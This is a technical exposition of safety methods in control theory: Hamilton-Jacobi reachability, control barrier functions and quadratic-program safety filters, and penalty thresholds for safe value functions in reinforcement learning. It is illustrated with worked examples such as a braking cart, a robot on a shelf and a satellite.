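Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) prove in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the finite-horizon value is the unique continuous viscosity solution, even for moving obstacles. They require only that the margin function be continuous.

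### Finite and infinite horizons

A longer horizon gives the system more time to fail, so V never increases as T grows. For an approaching cart, the value is x + vT + T²/2 when T is shorter than the stopping time |v|. At x = 1.5 and v = −2, the value is 0.625 for T = 0.5, 0 for T = 1, and −0.5 for all T ≥ 2 (direct calculation).

The finite-horizon safe set is therefore usually larger than the viability kernel, and confusing the two can be dangerous. If a cart holds v = −2 and brakes only when its value for T = 1 reaches zero, it starts braking at x = 1.5 and hits the wall at speed 1. A finite horizon is appropriate when the danger ends, for example once another vehicle has passed.

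To determine permanent safety, one can lengthen the horizon T until the value stops changing. This happens at T = 3 for carts with approach speeds up to 3. For the unstable plant, the value never quite stops changing, for the same reason that Saint-Pierre's algorithm never finishes there.

Choi and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on forward reachability, list two defects of dropping ∂V/∂T and solving for the infinite-horizon value directly. The value may be discontinuous (the plant's jumps at |x| = 1), and the equation may have several solutions. The cart's equation has infinitely many. For example, replacing every number above −1 in the cart's value function with −1 gives a function that is flat wherever it has changed. Its rate term is zero there, so the equation still holds, but the new function would classify every state as unsafe (direct calculation). Starting from V = g at T = 0 and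 lengthening the horizon avoids this false solution.

### States with a value of exactly zero

For the cart, V = 0 is safe under the open convention. With a disturbance, zero is harder to interpret. A positive value means that for every disturbance strategy, some control avoids failure, and a negative value means that some disturbance strategy causes failure under every control. In their 2005 theorem, Mitchell and colleagues also included every state with V = 0 in the tube.

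*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not always correct. In its counterexample, a point moves forward at speed 1 towards a single-point obstacle straight ahead. Its sideways velocity is u + d, where the control u can be anything from −1 to 1 but the disturbance d must be −1 or 1. The value is 0, yet the controller can avoid the obstacle. It first sets u = 0. Since d cannot be zero, the point will be off to one side at some moment before it draws level with the obstacle. From then on the controller pushes fully towards that side, and the disturbance can cancel this push but not reverse it. If d could take every value from −1 to 1, it could cancel the control at every moment and guarantee a collision.

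The corrected theorem requires the failure set to be closed. It also requires that, for each state and input, the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set, with no gaps like the one between −1 and 1. The safe states are then exactly those with V > 0. The mistake affected only states with V = 0, and according to the paper, practitioners need not worry about it.

### The optimal controller and the least-restrictive filter

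The value function also provides a controller. Where V < g, it picks the input that maximizes the worst-case rate,

u* = arg max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d).

Where V = g, the controller can use any input that keeps V from falling. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an older type of value function, the minimum time to reach failure, cannot guide a controller this way at safe states because it is constant there.

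For the cart, u* is full braking whenever v < 0. This applies at x = 2, where the cart must brake to avoid the wall, but also at x = 100 with v = −1, where it would stop 99.5 units from the wall. From x = 3, v = −2, the controller stops the cart at x = 1, although the cart could safely continue to the wall. The controller never lets V fall below its starting value, and wherever V = g it never lets the margin shrink. Choi and colleagues call this too restrictive for a filter that is supposed to let another controller perform its task.

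The usual remedy is the *least-restrictive filter*, which passes on the task controller's inputs while V is above a small threshold and applies u* otherwise. With a threshold of 0.1, a cart coasts at v = −2 until x = 2.1, then brakes. Bansal and colleagues describe an experiment in which a quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error under such a filter without crashing, although the safety analysis treated the aircraft as a point mass. The filter also intervened when new observations reduced confidence in the computed guarantee.

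Choi and colleagues (2021) object that the switching makes the motion jerky and the filter sensitive to numerical errors in ∇V. The cart's input jumps from zero to full braking at x = 2.1. If the task controller keeps pushing towards the wall and the filter always responds with u = 1, the cart then rocks back and forth near x = 0.1 while its input alternates between full acceleration towards the wall and full braking (direct calculation). A higher threshold would move this rocking farther from the wall but not stop it. Their solution, an HJ value with anti-discounting, restrains the system gradually as it nears the boundary.

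### Accuracy and cost on a grid

Solvers usually store V on a grid. Since V is continuous over a finite horizon, they can locate its zero level between grid points. Viability algorithms, according to Mitchell and colleagues, resolve the boundary only to the nearest cell. Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, which has three state variables and a known solution. Compared with about 240,000 exact boundary points, the computed boundary was off by less than 3% of a cell on average and by about one cell at worst. The computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one, whereas some viability algorithms guarantee which side it falls on.

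The same team ran about 1,600 examples with air traffic data from the control center in Oakland, California, checking whether one aircraft was in another's tube. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for viability kernels. Halving the grid spacing in n dimensions multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ and roughly doubles the number of time steps, because the step has to shrink with the spacing. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible.

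Twenty-one years later, the main change is speed. On a single workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen solve the pursuit game with 51 points per dimension in 9 milliseconds, or 112 times a second. A robot can therefore recompute its tube while it moves, as the wind or road surface changes. They solve a four-dimensional pursuit game 61 times a second with 31 points per dimension, but with 51 points it takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for most inner control loops. They write that the exponential growth with dimension is unchanged and that they "only move the constants". A six-dimensional grid with 51 points per dimension would have 17.6 billion cells, so one copy of the value function in single precision would take up 70 gigabytes (direct calculation), but the card has only 20.

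With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional tube was about 7% smaller than the one from a standard solver, so it counted more states as safe. The gap came from differences in numerical smoothing and in the treatment of the grid's edge, and it shrank to 0.6% or less once both programs handled these the same way. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band around the computed boundary as uncertain. They have not yet tested a continually recomputed tube as a safety filter on a robot, which they call the most direct test of their approach.

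Beyond four dimensions, researchers exploit special structure or accept a more limited result. Bansal and colleagues report exact tubes for 6- and 10-dimensional quadrotor models, which split into subsystems that can be solved separately. Where the split is not exact, treating the variables that link the subsystems as disturbances gives a safe but more cautious answer. *Hopf formulas* compute the value one state at a time, without a grid. They work best for linear systems, and recent versions handle nonlinear ones by treating the linearization error as an adversary. Neural networks can also approximate the value in high dimensions, but Weekly and Bayen note that the result is harder to certify.

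Uncertainty about the state itself does not have to add dimensions to the grid. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) consider a system whose state is only estimated. They replace the margin at the estimated state with the smallest margin among all states within a calibrated error bound, which in effect makes every obstacle larger. The guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and over a finite horizon.

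## Control barrier functions: safety as an inequality at every state

The viability kernel and the HJ value are computed backwards from the failure set over a whole region of states. The barrier approach avoids this computation. An engineer proposes a function h that is positive inside some set and zero on its boundary, then checks an inequality at every state in the set. If the inequality holds everywhere, the set is control invariant. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes this as certifying invariance without the difficult task of computing the system's reachable set. However, somebody has to find h, and the set it certifies is often smaller than the viability kernel.

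### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

For a set of this kind, Nagumo's condition becomes h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, where h' = ∇h·f(x, u) is the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. The condition does not constrain h' in the interior of the set. A controller that enforces only this condition has to switch abruptly when the system reaches the boundary, and Ames and colleagues warn that its input may then chatter.

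In the 2000s, researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps introduced *barrier certificates*, which in effect require h' ≥ 0 throughout the set. The first functions called "control barrier functions" extended this requirement to systems with a controller. This condition guarantees safety but is stricter than necessary, because h can never fall. For example, with h = 1 − x², an unstable plant that starts at x = 0 would have to stay there, even though every state in [−1, 1] is viable.

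The modern version lets h fall, but the allowed rate shrinks to zero as h does. Its inventors first worked with *reciprocal* barrier functions such as 1/h, which grow without limit towards the boundary. The 2016 paper also covers functions that equal zero there, which are easier to handle on an embedded computer because their values stay bounded. Ames and colleagues made these the standard form in their 2019 survey, where they also point out that viability theory had already considered the special case h' ≥ −h.

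### The definition

Let C be the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. A *control barrier function* (CBF) for C is a continuously differentiable function h that is zero on the boundary of C, positive in its interior, and satisfies the *barrier inequality*: for every x in C, some allowed input u gives

∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The same function α must work at every state. It must be an *extended class K∞* function, meaning that it is continuous, strictly increasing, and unbounded above and below, with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. To be useful for safety, C must also lie inside the constraint set. C is then the certified set.

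Some definitions also impose the inequality on states outside C, which affects whether the system returns to C after leaving it. Others do not require h to be differentiable.

### Why the certified set is invariant

Suppose that a controller satisfies the inequality with α(h) = γh. Multiply h by a growing exponential and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(γt)·h) = e^(γt)·(h' + γh) ≥ 0.

The product never falls below its starting value h(0), so

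h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

If h starts positive, it stays positive, so the system cannot leave C. This is the *comparison argument*. For other choices of α, we compare h with the solution of y' = −α(y), which never reaches zero if α is Lipschitz.

The full theorem in the 2019 survey also covers trajectories that start on the boundary. It assumes that the controller is Lipschitz (a CBF does not guarantee that such a controller exists) and that the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Ames and colleagues note that the 2016 paper relied on the gradient condition without stating it.

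The unstable plant shows why the gradient matters. The interval [−1.5, 1.5] is not control invariant, yet h = (2.25 − x²)³ is positive inside it, zero at its ends, and satisfies the barrier inequality with α(h) = 4.5·h^(2/3) (direct calculation). The gradient of h vanishes at x = 1.5, so the inequality holds there even though the plant is still moving outwards. The comparison argument doesn't show that the state stays in the interval either, because the solution of y' = −4.5·y^(2/3) reaches zero in finite time.

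The lower bound on h(t) is also useful in its own right. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) argue in *Viscosity CBFs* that Nagumo's theorem would be enough if control invariance were the only aim. A CBF also limits how fast the system can approach the boundary, and this makes it practical to filter another controller's inputs.

### The quadratic program

In many systems, including both test systems, the input enters the dynamics linearly. The barrier inequality is then linear in u. Given a desired input u_des from a task controller, a filter can solve

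minimize |u − u_des|² over the allowed inputs, subject to ∇h·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its solution is the desired input if that input satisfies the inequality, and otherwise the nearest input that does. With one barrier inequality and no input limits, the solution has an explicit formula. According to the 2016 paper, controllers of this type had already run on robots and scale-model cars 200 to 1,000 times a second.

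For the plant, take h = 1 − x² and γ = 1. The inequality is −2x(x + u) ≥ −(1 − x²), which requires u ≤ 0.25 at x = 0.5, u ≤ −0.79 at x = 0.9, and u ≤ −1 at x = 1. If the task controller always outputs u = 0, the filter first intervenes at x = 0.577, and the plant then approaches x = 1 more and more slowly (direct calculation).

The program can also include the task. Ames and colleagues do this for adaptive cruise control, where a car should hold a set speed but keep at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Their barrier function is D − 1.8v, with D the gap in meters and v the car's speed in meters per second. The speed target enters as a second inequality with an adjustable slack, so it can be violated when necessary to keep the gap. In one simulation, a car with a target of 22 m/s starts 150 m behind another moving at 10 m/s. It reaches its target speed, then slows to match the car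 in front, and keeps the required gap throughout.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of CBFs on a much faster vehicle, the VISTA F-16 jet.

### Barrier functions for the braking cart

The cart's distance to the wall, h = x, fails as a control barrier function because its rate of change, h' = v, does not contain the input u. At x = 1 and v = −2 with γ = 1, the inequality requires −2 ≥ −1, which is false for every input. A different α cannot fix this, because at any distance the cart may be approaching fast enough to violate the inequality. Control engineers say that the distance has *relative degree* two because the input first appears in its second derivative.

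A function that works has to include the velocity. One choice is

h = x − v² when v < 0, and h = x when v ≥ 0.

For v < 0, the rate of change of h is h' = v − 2vu = |v|(2u − 1). Braking at u = 0.5 makes this zero, so the inequality can always be satisfied. For v ≥ 0, h' = v, which is never negative. The two formulas join smoothly at v = 0 and the gradient is never zero, so h is a CBF. Its certified set contains the approaching carts that could stop using only half their braking power.

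The cart's HJ value, which is x − v²/2 for v < 0, is also a CBF, and it certifies the whole viability kernel. For an approaching cart with γ = 1, the two functions impose different lower limits on the input:

- With x − v², u ≥ 1/2 − (x − v²)/(2|v|).
- With x − v²/2, u ≥ 1 − (x − v²/2)/|v|.

At x = 5 and v = −2, the first requires u ≥ 0.25, so the cart must brake. The second requires only u ≥ −0.5, so the cart may accelerate towards the wall at half power. A cart coasting at v = −2 has to start braking at x = 6 under the first and at x = 4 under the second (direct calculation). The least-restrictive filter with a threshold of zero would not intervene until x = 2, where it would brake fully.

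The barrier filter applies the brakes more gradually. If the cart starts at x = 5, v = −2 and the task controller commands u = 0, the filter with x − v² raises the braking from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.47 when the cart is about 0.25 from the wall. The braking then eases as the cart gets closer, and the cart never touches the wall (direct calculation).

The reserve excludes some viable states, such as x = 3, v = −2, where x − v² is −1. But x − v² remains a CBF if the brakes are somewhat weaker. Even with the earlier disturbance of up to 0.2 on the acceleration, the cart can brake harder than the 0.5 it needs. With that disturbance, x − v²/2 is no longer a CBF, because on the curved boundary it falls at up to 0.2|v| even under full braking (direct calculation).

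The barrier function in the 2016 paper's lane-keeping example has the same form. It is the distance left to the lane edge minus the distance the car needs to stop its sideways motion using the maximum permitted sideways acceleration.

### Barrier functions that start from distance

Engineers often prefer to start from distance and let a general recipe add the velocity. For the cart, the recipe first requires v + κx ≥ 0, with a gain κ > 0, and then applies a barrier inequality to that quantity. The result is

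u + 2κv + κ²x ≥ 0.

Ames and colleagues call this an exponential CBF, and high-order CBFs generalize it. The system must start in a state that satisfies both x ≥ 0 and the first condition.

The recipe does not account for input limits. On the line v = −κx, the inequality requires u ≥ κ|v|, which the cart can supply only at speeds up to 1/κ. With κ = 1, a cart at x = 4 and v = −4 satisfies the first condition, but it would need u ≥ 4, and no available input can prevent a crash. If something else keeps the approach speed below 2, the largest gain that works is κ = 0.5. With that gain, a cart moving at speed 2 must be at least 4 units away, twice its actual stopping distance (direct calculation).

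*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. A steep α allows a fast approach but requires strong control at the last moment, which may exceed the limits. A shallow α is easier to satisfy but keeps the robot away from obstacles it could safely approach.

Kim tested it on simulated robots with double-integrator dynamics and an acceleration limit of 5 m/s², moving among ten round obstacles. Each setting was run 100 times. With a gain of 1 or 2, no trial ended in a collision at any of the speed limits from 1 to 5 m/s. With a gain of 5, between 50% and 82% of trials did, depending on the speed limit. A filter that only checked positions a step or two ahead led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. Kim cautions that the runs without collisions do not prove that those gains are valid.

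### When the program has no solution

If no allowed input satisfies the inequality at some state, the quadratic program is *infeasible* there, and the filter has no defined output. This can happen when a barrier function ignores the limits on the input. The first barrier function in the cruise-control example assumed unlimited braking, and the simulated car exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration. Ames and colleagues had to derive new functions that accounted for how hard each car could brake.

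Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, separate two causes of infeasibility because they need different repairs. *Intrinsic* infeasibility means that the set itself is not control invariant. No choice of h or α then helps, so the designer must shrink the set or strengthen the actuators. In their demonstration, a double integrator is moving too fast towards a wall. Raising the gain from 4 to 8 when the program becomes infeasible restores feasibility for a while, but the system still crosses the wall.

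One measure of how far a set is from being control invariant is the ratio of the control needed to stay inside it at the worst boundary point to the control available. A set is control invariant exactly when this ratio is at most 1. The ratio is 1.5 for the plant's interval [−1.5, 1.5], 1 for the cart's kernel and 0.5 for the set x ≥ v². It is infinite for the cart's whole constraint set, because no amount of braking at the wall changes the position immediately (direct calculation).

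*Representational* infeasibility means that the set is control invariant but h or α is badly chosen. Their example, with its constant set to 1, is x' = x(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ 0.25, on the interval [−1, 1]. The control can hold the system at the ends of the interval, but farther inside, the outward drift is too strong to cancel. At x = 0.7, the slowest rate at which the control can make h = 1 − x² fall is about 0.2548. The inequality allows a rate of only 0.1275 with γ = 0.25, but 0.255 with γ = 0.5 (direct calculation), so a larger γ does repair the problem here.

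Even without input limits, raising γ does not always make the program feasible. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) considers linear systems that must stay outside an ellipsoid, with a quadratic barrier function and unlimited inputs. If the program is feasible throughout the safe set for one positive gain, it is feasible for every positive gain, so changing the gain cannot fix infeasibility. Multiple barrier functions must be tested together because their inequalities may conflict.

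Some engineers avoid infeasibility by letting the program violate the barrier inequality with a penalty. The filter then always has an output but no longer guarantees safety. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) used such a program as a baseline for making a generative model's outputs obey constraints. The original inequality became infeasible at some point in every example, and the relaxed version sometimes violated the constraints.

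### Finding a valid function

Kim complains that many papers pick a function from geometry, such as the distance to an obstacle, call it a CBF and cite the invariance theorem without doing the hard part, which is checking the inequality under the real input limits. Until someone checks the inequality, the function is only a *candidate* CBF, and the theorem shows only that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

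Experiments may not reveal the mistake. A robot modeled as x' = u stops as soon as u = 0, so almost any filter keeps it away from fixed obstacles. In Kim's simulations of such robots, those using the simple look-ahead check didn't collide with anything either.

One way to construct a CBF is to choose a single evasive maneuver, such as braking or swerving, and define h(x) as the smallest margin the system reaches when it performs that maneuver from x. Ames and colleagues give conditions under which this h is a CBF. For the cart, braking at half power gives x − v² and braking at full power gives x − v²/2 (direct calculation). The construction resembles the HJ value but considers one maneuver instead of searching over all controls, so a poor choice of maneuver gives a small certified set. Without a formula for the trajectory, a computer has to simulate the maneuver and estimate the gradient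 of h numerically, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

Another method is to search for a polynomial h. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so one can write each required inequality as a polynomial that must be nonnegative, then look for an h that makes each of these polynomials a sum of squares. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, which makes the search hard, so programs usually fix some of them, solve for the rest, then swap the two groups and repeat. The method works only when the dynamics are polynomial.

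Neither method covers every system. *Braking within Barriers* (2025), which develops maneuver-based filters for vehicles, still calls finding a valid CBF hard, especially with input limits. Choi and colleagues list the lack of a general construction as the main drawback of CBFs, because hand-designed functions often certify a set much smaller than the viability kernel.

### When a safe set must have a control barrier function

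*Converse theorems* give conditions under which a set that some controller keeps invariant has a CBF. If the set is *compact* (closed and bounded) and some Lipschitz controller keeps it invariant, every candidate function with a nonzero gradient on the boundary is a CBF.

The proof in the 2016 paper uses the freedom to choose α. For each r ≥ 0, the fastest rate at which h falls under the safe controller, over the states where h is between 0 and r, is finite because those states form a compact set. At r = 0 this rate cannot be positive, by Nagumo's theorem. One can therefore choose an α that is at least as large as this rate for every r, which makes the inequality hold. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states the theorem for controllers that respect given input limits.

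The functions 1 − x², 1 − x⁴ and any other suitable candidate therefore work for the plant's kernel [−1, 1]. However, the theorem guarantees only that some α works, so an engineer who fixes α in advance can still run into representational infeasibility.

On unbounded sets the choice of function matters. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give the example

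x' = xy + 1,  y' = −y + u,

with the safe set x ≥ 0. On the boundary x = 0, the first equation gives x' = 1, so the system moves inwards whatever the controller does. The set is therefore safe.

The obvious candidate h = x nevertheless fails. Its rate of change is xy + 1, which at x = 1 is −9 for y = −10 and −999 for y = −1000. Since h = 1 at all these states, α(1) would have to be larger than every number. The candidate h = x·e^y describes the same set, and its rate of change is

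e^y·(xy + 1) + x·e^y·(−y + u) = e^y·(1 + xu).

With u = 0 this is e^y, which is always positive, so the inequality holds for any α. The second function works because the factor e^y grows as y rises back towards zero, and this growth exactly cancels the term xy.

Mestres and Cortés prove that a CBF exists for several classes of unbounded safe sets. In one class, each set has a safe controller that keeps h above some positive number along every trajectory starting in the interior, though the number may depend on the starting state. The proof takes the smallest value of h along each trajectory, as in the maneuver method, and smooths the result. In another class, the dynamics, the safe controller and h are all polynomial.

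They leave open whether every safe set has a CBF. Their theorem does not cover, for example, the system x' = e^x·sin x with the safe set sin x ≥ 0, although this set has the CBF e^(−2x)·sin x, with α(h) = √(5h) for h ≥ 0 (direct calculation). They note that every safe set does have a CBF if the definition allows h to be zero in the interior as well as on the boundary.

Their solution is an *extended* CBF, for which α may also grow with the state's distance from the origin. Every candidate function for a safe set is then an extended CBF if its gradient is nonzero on the boundary. In the example above, h = x qualifies because xy + 1 ≥ −x·√(x² + y²) whenever x ≥ 0. Any Lipschitz controller that satisfies the extended inequality still keeps the set invariant, but the limit on how fast h may fall can now depend on the distance from the origin.

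## Safe value functions: safety as a property of the optimal task value

The viability kernel, the HJ value and control barrier functions all leave the task to a separate controller. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually combines task and safety by subtracting a penalty for failure from the task reward, and an algorithm searches for the controller with the highest total. Most practitioners pick the penalty by trial and error.

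Massiani and colleagues prove that such a penalty guarantees safety above some finite threshold if every unviable state leads to failure within some fixed time. In theory no penalty is too large, so a designer who cannot compute the threshold can choose a very large penalty.

### The constrained problem and the penalized problem

Besides its return G(x, u), the discounted sum of its rewards, a controller u has a *discounted risk*

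ρ(x, u) = e^(−t_f/τ),

where t_f is the time at which it fails. If it never fails, the risk is zero.

The *constrained problem* is to maximize the return using only safe controllers, meaning those that avoid failure from every viable state. Its value V(x) exists only inside the kernel. The *penalized problem* allows every controller but charges a penalty p at the moment of failure:

V_p(x) = sup over all u of [G(x, u) − p·ρ(x, u)].

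An algorithm that solves the constrained problem directly needs the viability kernel, or something equivalent, to determine which controllers are safe. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the penalized problem because it only requires detecting failures when they happen.

A value function is a *safe value function* (SVF) if all of its optimal controllers are safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. The definition covers all optimal controllers because the designer doesn't choose which one a learning algorithm returns. If a safe and an unsafe controller were both optimal, the algorithm might return the unsafe one.

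If V_p is an SVF, it equals V everywhere in the kernel, because its optimal controllers never incur the penalty. Raising p further changes nothing inside the kernel, while the values outside it keep falling without limit.

An ordinary value function can encode the safety constraint because requiring zero risk is the same as confining the system to the kernel and allowing only the inputs that keep it there. This leaves an ordinary optimization problem on a smaller set of states. Constraints that allow a small risk of failure don't reduce to such a problem, and the theorem does not cover them.

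### The zeroth-order condition

For systems in continuous time, Massiani and colleagues give a simple test for safety. The *zeroth-order condition* is

sup of V_p over unviable states < inf of V over viable states.

Every unviable state must have a lower value than every viable state, with a gap between the two sets of values. The name reflects that the condition compares values rather than slopes.

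To see why the condition implies safety, suppose a controller starts in a viable state and eventually fails. Its trajectory leaves the kernel for good at some time T. A second controller can copy the first until just before T and then switch to the best safe behavior. Both collect the same rewards up to the switch. Afterwards, the first can get at most the best unviable value, while the second gets at least the worst viable value. The rewards between the switch and T become negligible as the switch moves closer to T, so the second controller scores strictly higher if it switches late enough. The first controller is therefore not optimal.

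So every optimal controller is safe. Because safe controllers incur no penalty, every optimal controller also solves the constrained problem.

In discrete time, the step that leaves the kernel carries a reward of its own, and this could tip the balance. The condition therefore adds one term to each side. With γ as the discount per step, it becomes

R_leave + γ·sup V_p < R_stay + γ·inf V,

where R_leave is the highest reward for any state and input that do not lead into the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for any that do.

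The condition is stricter than necessary. It compares the best unviable state with the worst viable state, even if no trajectory connects them. It also requires a gap, though some value functions are safe without one.

### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty threshold follows from the single assumption that a system starting in any unviable state will fail by a common time T_f, whatever the controller does.

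Let R be the highest reward available at any unviable state. If the system fails after a time t, it collects at most Rτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) before failing, and the penalty then costs p·e^(−t/τ). The total is at most

Rτ − (Rτ + p)·e^(−t/τ).

For a large enough p this bound rises with t, because a later failure counts for less. The highest it can go is its value at t = T_f. Requiring that to be lower than the worst viable value and solving for p gives

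p* = (Rτ − inf V)·e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

Every penalty above p* produces an SVF.

The bracket measures the incentive to leave the kernel. Rτ is the return a controller would get by collecting the highest unviable reward forever, and inf V is the lowest return a well-controlled system can expect while staying safe. The exponential factor compensates for discounting, which can shrink the penalty to as little as e^(−T_f/τ) of its original size by the time it is applied. The final term lowers the threshold when R is positive, because failure ends the run and the lost rewards already act as a penalty. Massiani and colleagues note that the result extends to failures that don't end the run, but with a higher threshold, because the system can keep collecting rewards afterwards.

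The exponential factor usually matters most, so a short-sighted controller (small τ) needs a very large penalty when the system fails slowly (large T_f). If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then inf V is at least 0, and a penalty of τ(e^(T_f/τ) − 1) is enough. This penalty is 1.7τ when T_f = τ, 147τ when T_f = 5τ, and about 22,000τ when T_f = 10τ (direct calculation).

The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but not necessarily the smallest one. Its inputs are also hard to obtain, since inf V depends on the solution of the constrained problem. A designer can replace inf V with τ times the lowest possible reward, but this makes the penalty larger than necessary.

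### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues solve one example exactly. A robot on a shelf that runs from x = 0 to x = L can drive at speed v in either direction or stand still. If it crosses the ledge at x = 0, it falls for a time T_f and breaks on the ground. The kernel is the whole shelf.

The reward is deliberately bad, giving the robot −1 per time unit on the shelf, +1 per time unit while falling, and 0 once it reaches the far end or the ground. Without a penalty, a robot near the ledge gets the most reward by driving off it.

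With L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, a robot at the ledge needs 5 time units to reach the far end, for a discounted return of −0.993. If T_f = 1, the return from falling is 1 − (1 + p)/e, and the two returns are equal at p = 4.42. For T_f = 3 this threshold is 39.0. The general formula is exact here, so with any penalty below the threshold the robot jumps from some starting states.

Smaller penalties still help a little. With T_f = 1 and p = 2, a robot that starts to the left of x = 0.49 drives off the ledge, and one that starts to the right drives to the far end. The dividing point is 0.32 at p = 4 and 0.07 at p = 4.4 (direct calculation). Testing the robot only from the middle of the shelf would therefore miss the failures at p = 4.

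The threshold depends on the discount time τ in two opposing ways. For T_f = 1 (direct calculation from the paper's formula):

| τ | Penalty threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 |

When τ is small, a penalty one time unit away has little effect on the robot's choice. When τ is large, the penalty matters more, but so does the low reward for crossing the shelf, so the robot has more to gain by jumping. Increasing τ therefore doesn't always favor safety if safe states have low rewards.

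Massiani and colleagues also conclude from the role of T_f that if one unviable state leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one. In the shelf example, a designer who counted crossing the ledge as the failure, instead of hitting the ground, would need a penalty of only 0.993, however long the fall (direct calculation).

### The satellite and the design of rewards

The second example is a satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from a planet. With x₁ as its distance and x₂ as its radial velocity, the dynamics are

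x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −10/x₁² + 0.01x₁ + u,  |u| ≤ 1.

The satellite fails if it crashes (x₁ ≤ 1) or drifts out of radio range (x₁ ≥ 15). Its task is to reach x₁ = 10, where gravity and the centrifugal term cancel, so it can rest there without thrust.

Massiani and colleagues put the states on a 401 × 301 grid, hold each input for one second, and compute the value functions by brute force with γ = 0.6. They then compare rewards that a designer might choose.

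| Reward | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 at the resting point, 0 elsewhere | any positive penalty |
| 0 everywhere | any positive penalty |
| 1 whenever x₁ is between 9 and 11, at any velocity | 111 |
| −u², and a further −1 whenever the speed is 2 or more | 136 |

The first reward is given only for success. A satellite that is going to crash cannot reach the resting point and stay there, so unviable states receive no reward. In this system every viable state can reach the resting point, so the optimal controller would be safe even without a penalty. The second reward includes no task, and its value function is nonzero only where failure is certain.

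The third reward, which looks like a harmless simplification of the first, also rewards satellites that pass through the target zone too fast to avoid a later crash. The fourth gives some viable states such low rewards that, if the penalty is small, crashing early yields a higher return. In both cases the value function still peaks in the right place, so a designer who checked only the peak would miss the problem.

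These results fit the formula, in which positive rewards outside the kernel raise R and negative rewards inside it lower inf V. Both can therefore raise the threshold. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never do, and Massiani and colleagues call these benign. The advice is hard to follow exactly because the designer rarely knows the kernel. But the designer can often identify some states that are certainly viable and some that are certainly not, and place positive rewards in the former and negative rewards in the latter.

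Even a sufficient penalty may leave little room for error. With the zero reward and a penalty of 1, the two sides of the zeroth-order condition differ by only 0.0054. With the fourth reward and a penalty of 136, they differ by about 0.01. An algorithm that learns values from data could easily make errors of that size.

### When failure can take arbitrarily long

The unstable plant violates the assumption behind the threshold because the longest possible delay from x = 1 + ε is ln(1/ε) time units, which grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

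Suppose the plant receives a reward of 1 per time unit outside its kernel [−1, 1] and 0 inside. A safe controller earns nothing. A controller that moves out to 1 + ε and then pushes back as hard as it can earns about

τ − (τ + p)·ε^(1/τ).

For any finite penalty p, this is positive if ε is small enough, so no finite penalty makes this value function safe (direct calculation). With τ = 1 and p = 100, leaving is better than staying whenever ε is below 0.0099. Raising p to 1,000 only lowers that threshold to 0.001.

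This problem has no optimal controller, because a smaller ε always gives a higher total. Massiani and colleagues assume that an optimal controller exists. The conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, because an SVF would have to match V at x = 1, where V is 0 but V_p is τ for every penalty.

A finite grid hides the difficulty because it has a smallest possible overshoot δ, which bounds the failure times and so guarantees a finite penalty threshold. For the plant, this threshold is roughly τ(δ^(−1/τ) − 1), which grows without limit as the grid becomes finer. With τ = 1, it is 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001 (direct calculation).

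The satellite has the same problem. Massiani and colleagues say that its continuous-time model violates the assumption and that the grid version satisfies it trivially. The continuous-time model violates it because, at a point near x₁ = 3.11, full outward thrust exactly balances the inward pull. Like the plant at x = 1, the satellite can hover there, but the slightest inward deviation grows.

A satellite that passes x₁ = 10 moving inward at slightly more than 3.2 will crash, but it can first stay near 3.11 for an arbitrarily long time. Under the third reward, it has already collected reward for crossing the target zone, whereas a viable satellite hovering at 3.11 can never collect any. Direct calculation shows that the zeroth-order condition therefore fails for every penalty in continuous time. The figure of 111 is for a grid with a spacing of 0.04 and a one-second time step.

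Massiani and colleagues reply that the problem lies in the model, not the assumption. A standard model of walking, the linear inverted pendulum, predicts that some robots will inevitably fall, but only after infinitely many steps. In numerical studies of similar models, and on real robots, any walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. They also cite a study of honeybees, whose pattern of slowing down as they land should theoretically make touchdown take forever. In practice, the bee's legs reach the surface in finite time.

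The point is fair for most machines, because noise would soon push a real plant away from 1.000001 in one direction or the other. But the bound on failure time then comes from the size of the noise or the resolution of the actuators, and the designer needs a number for that bound because T_f appears in an exponent.

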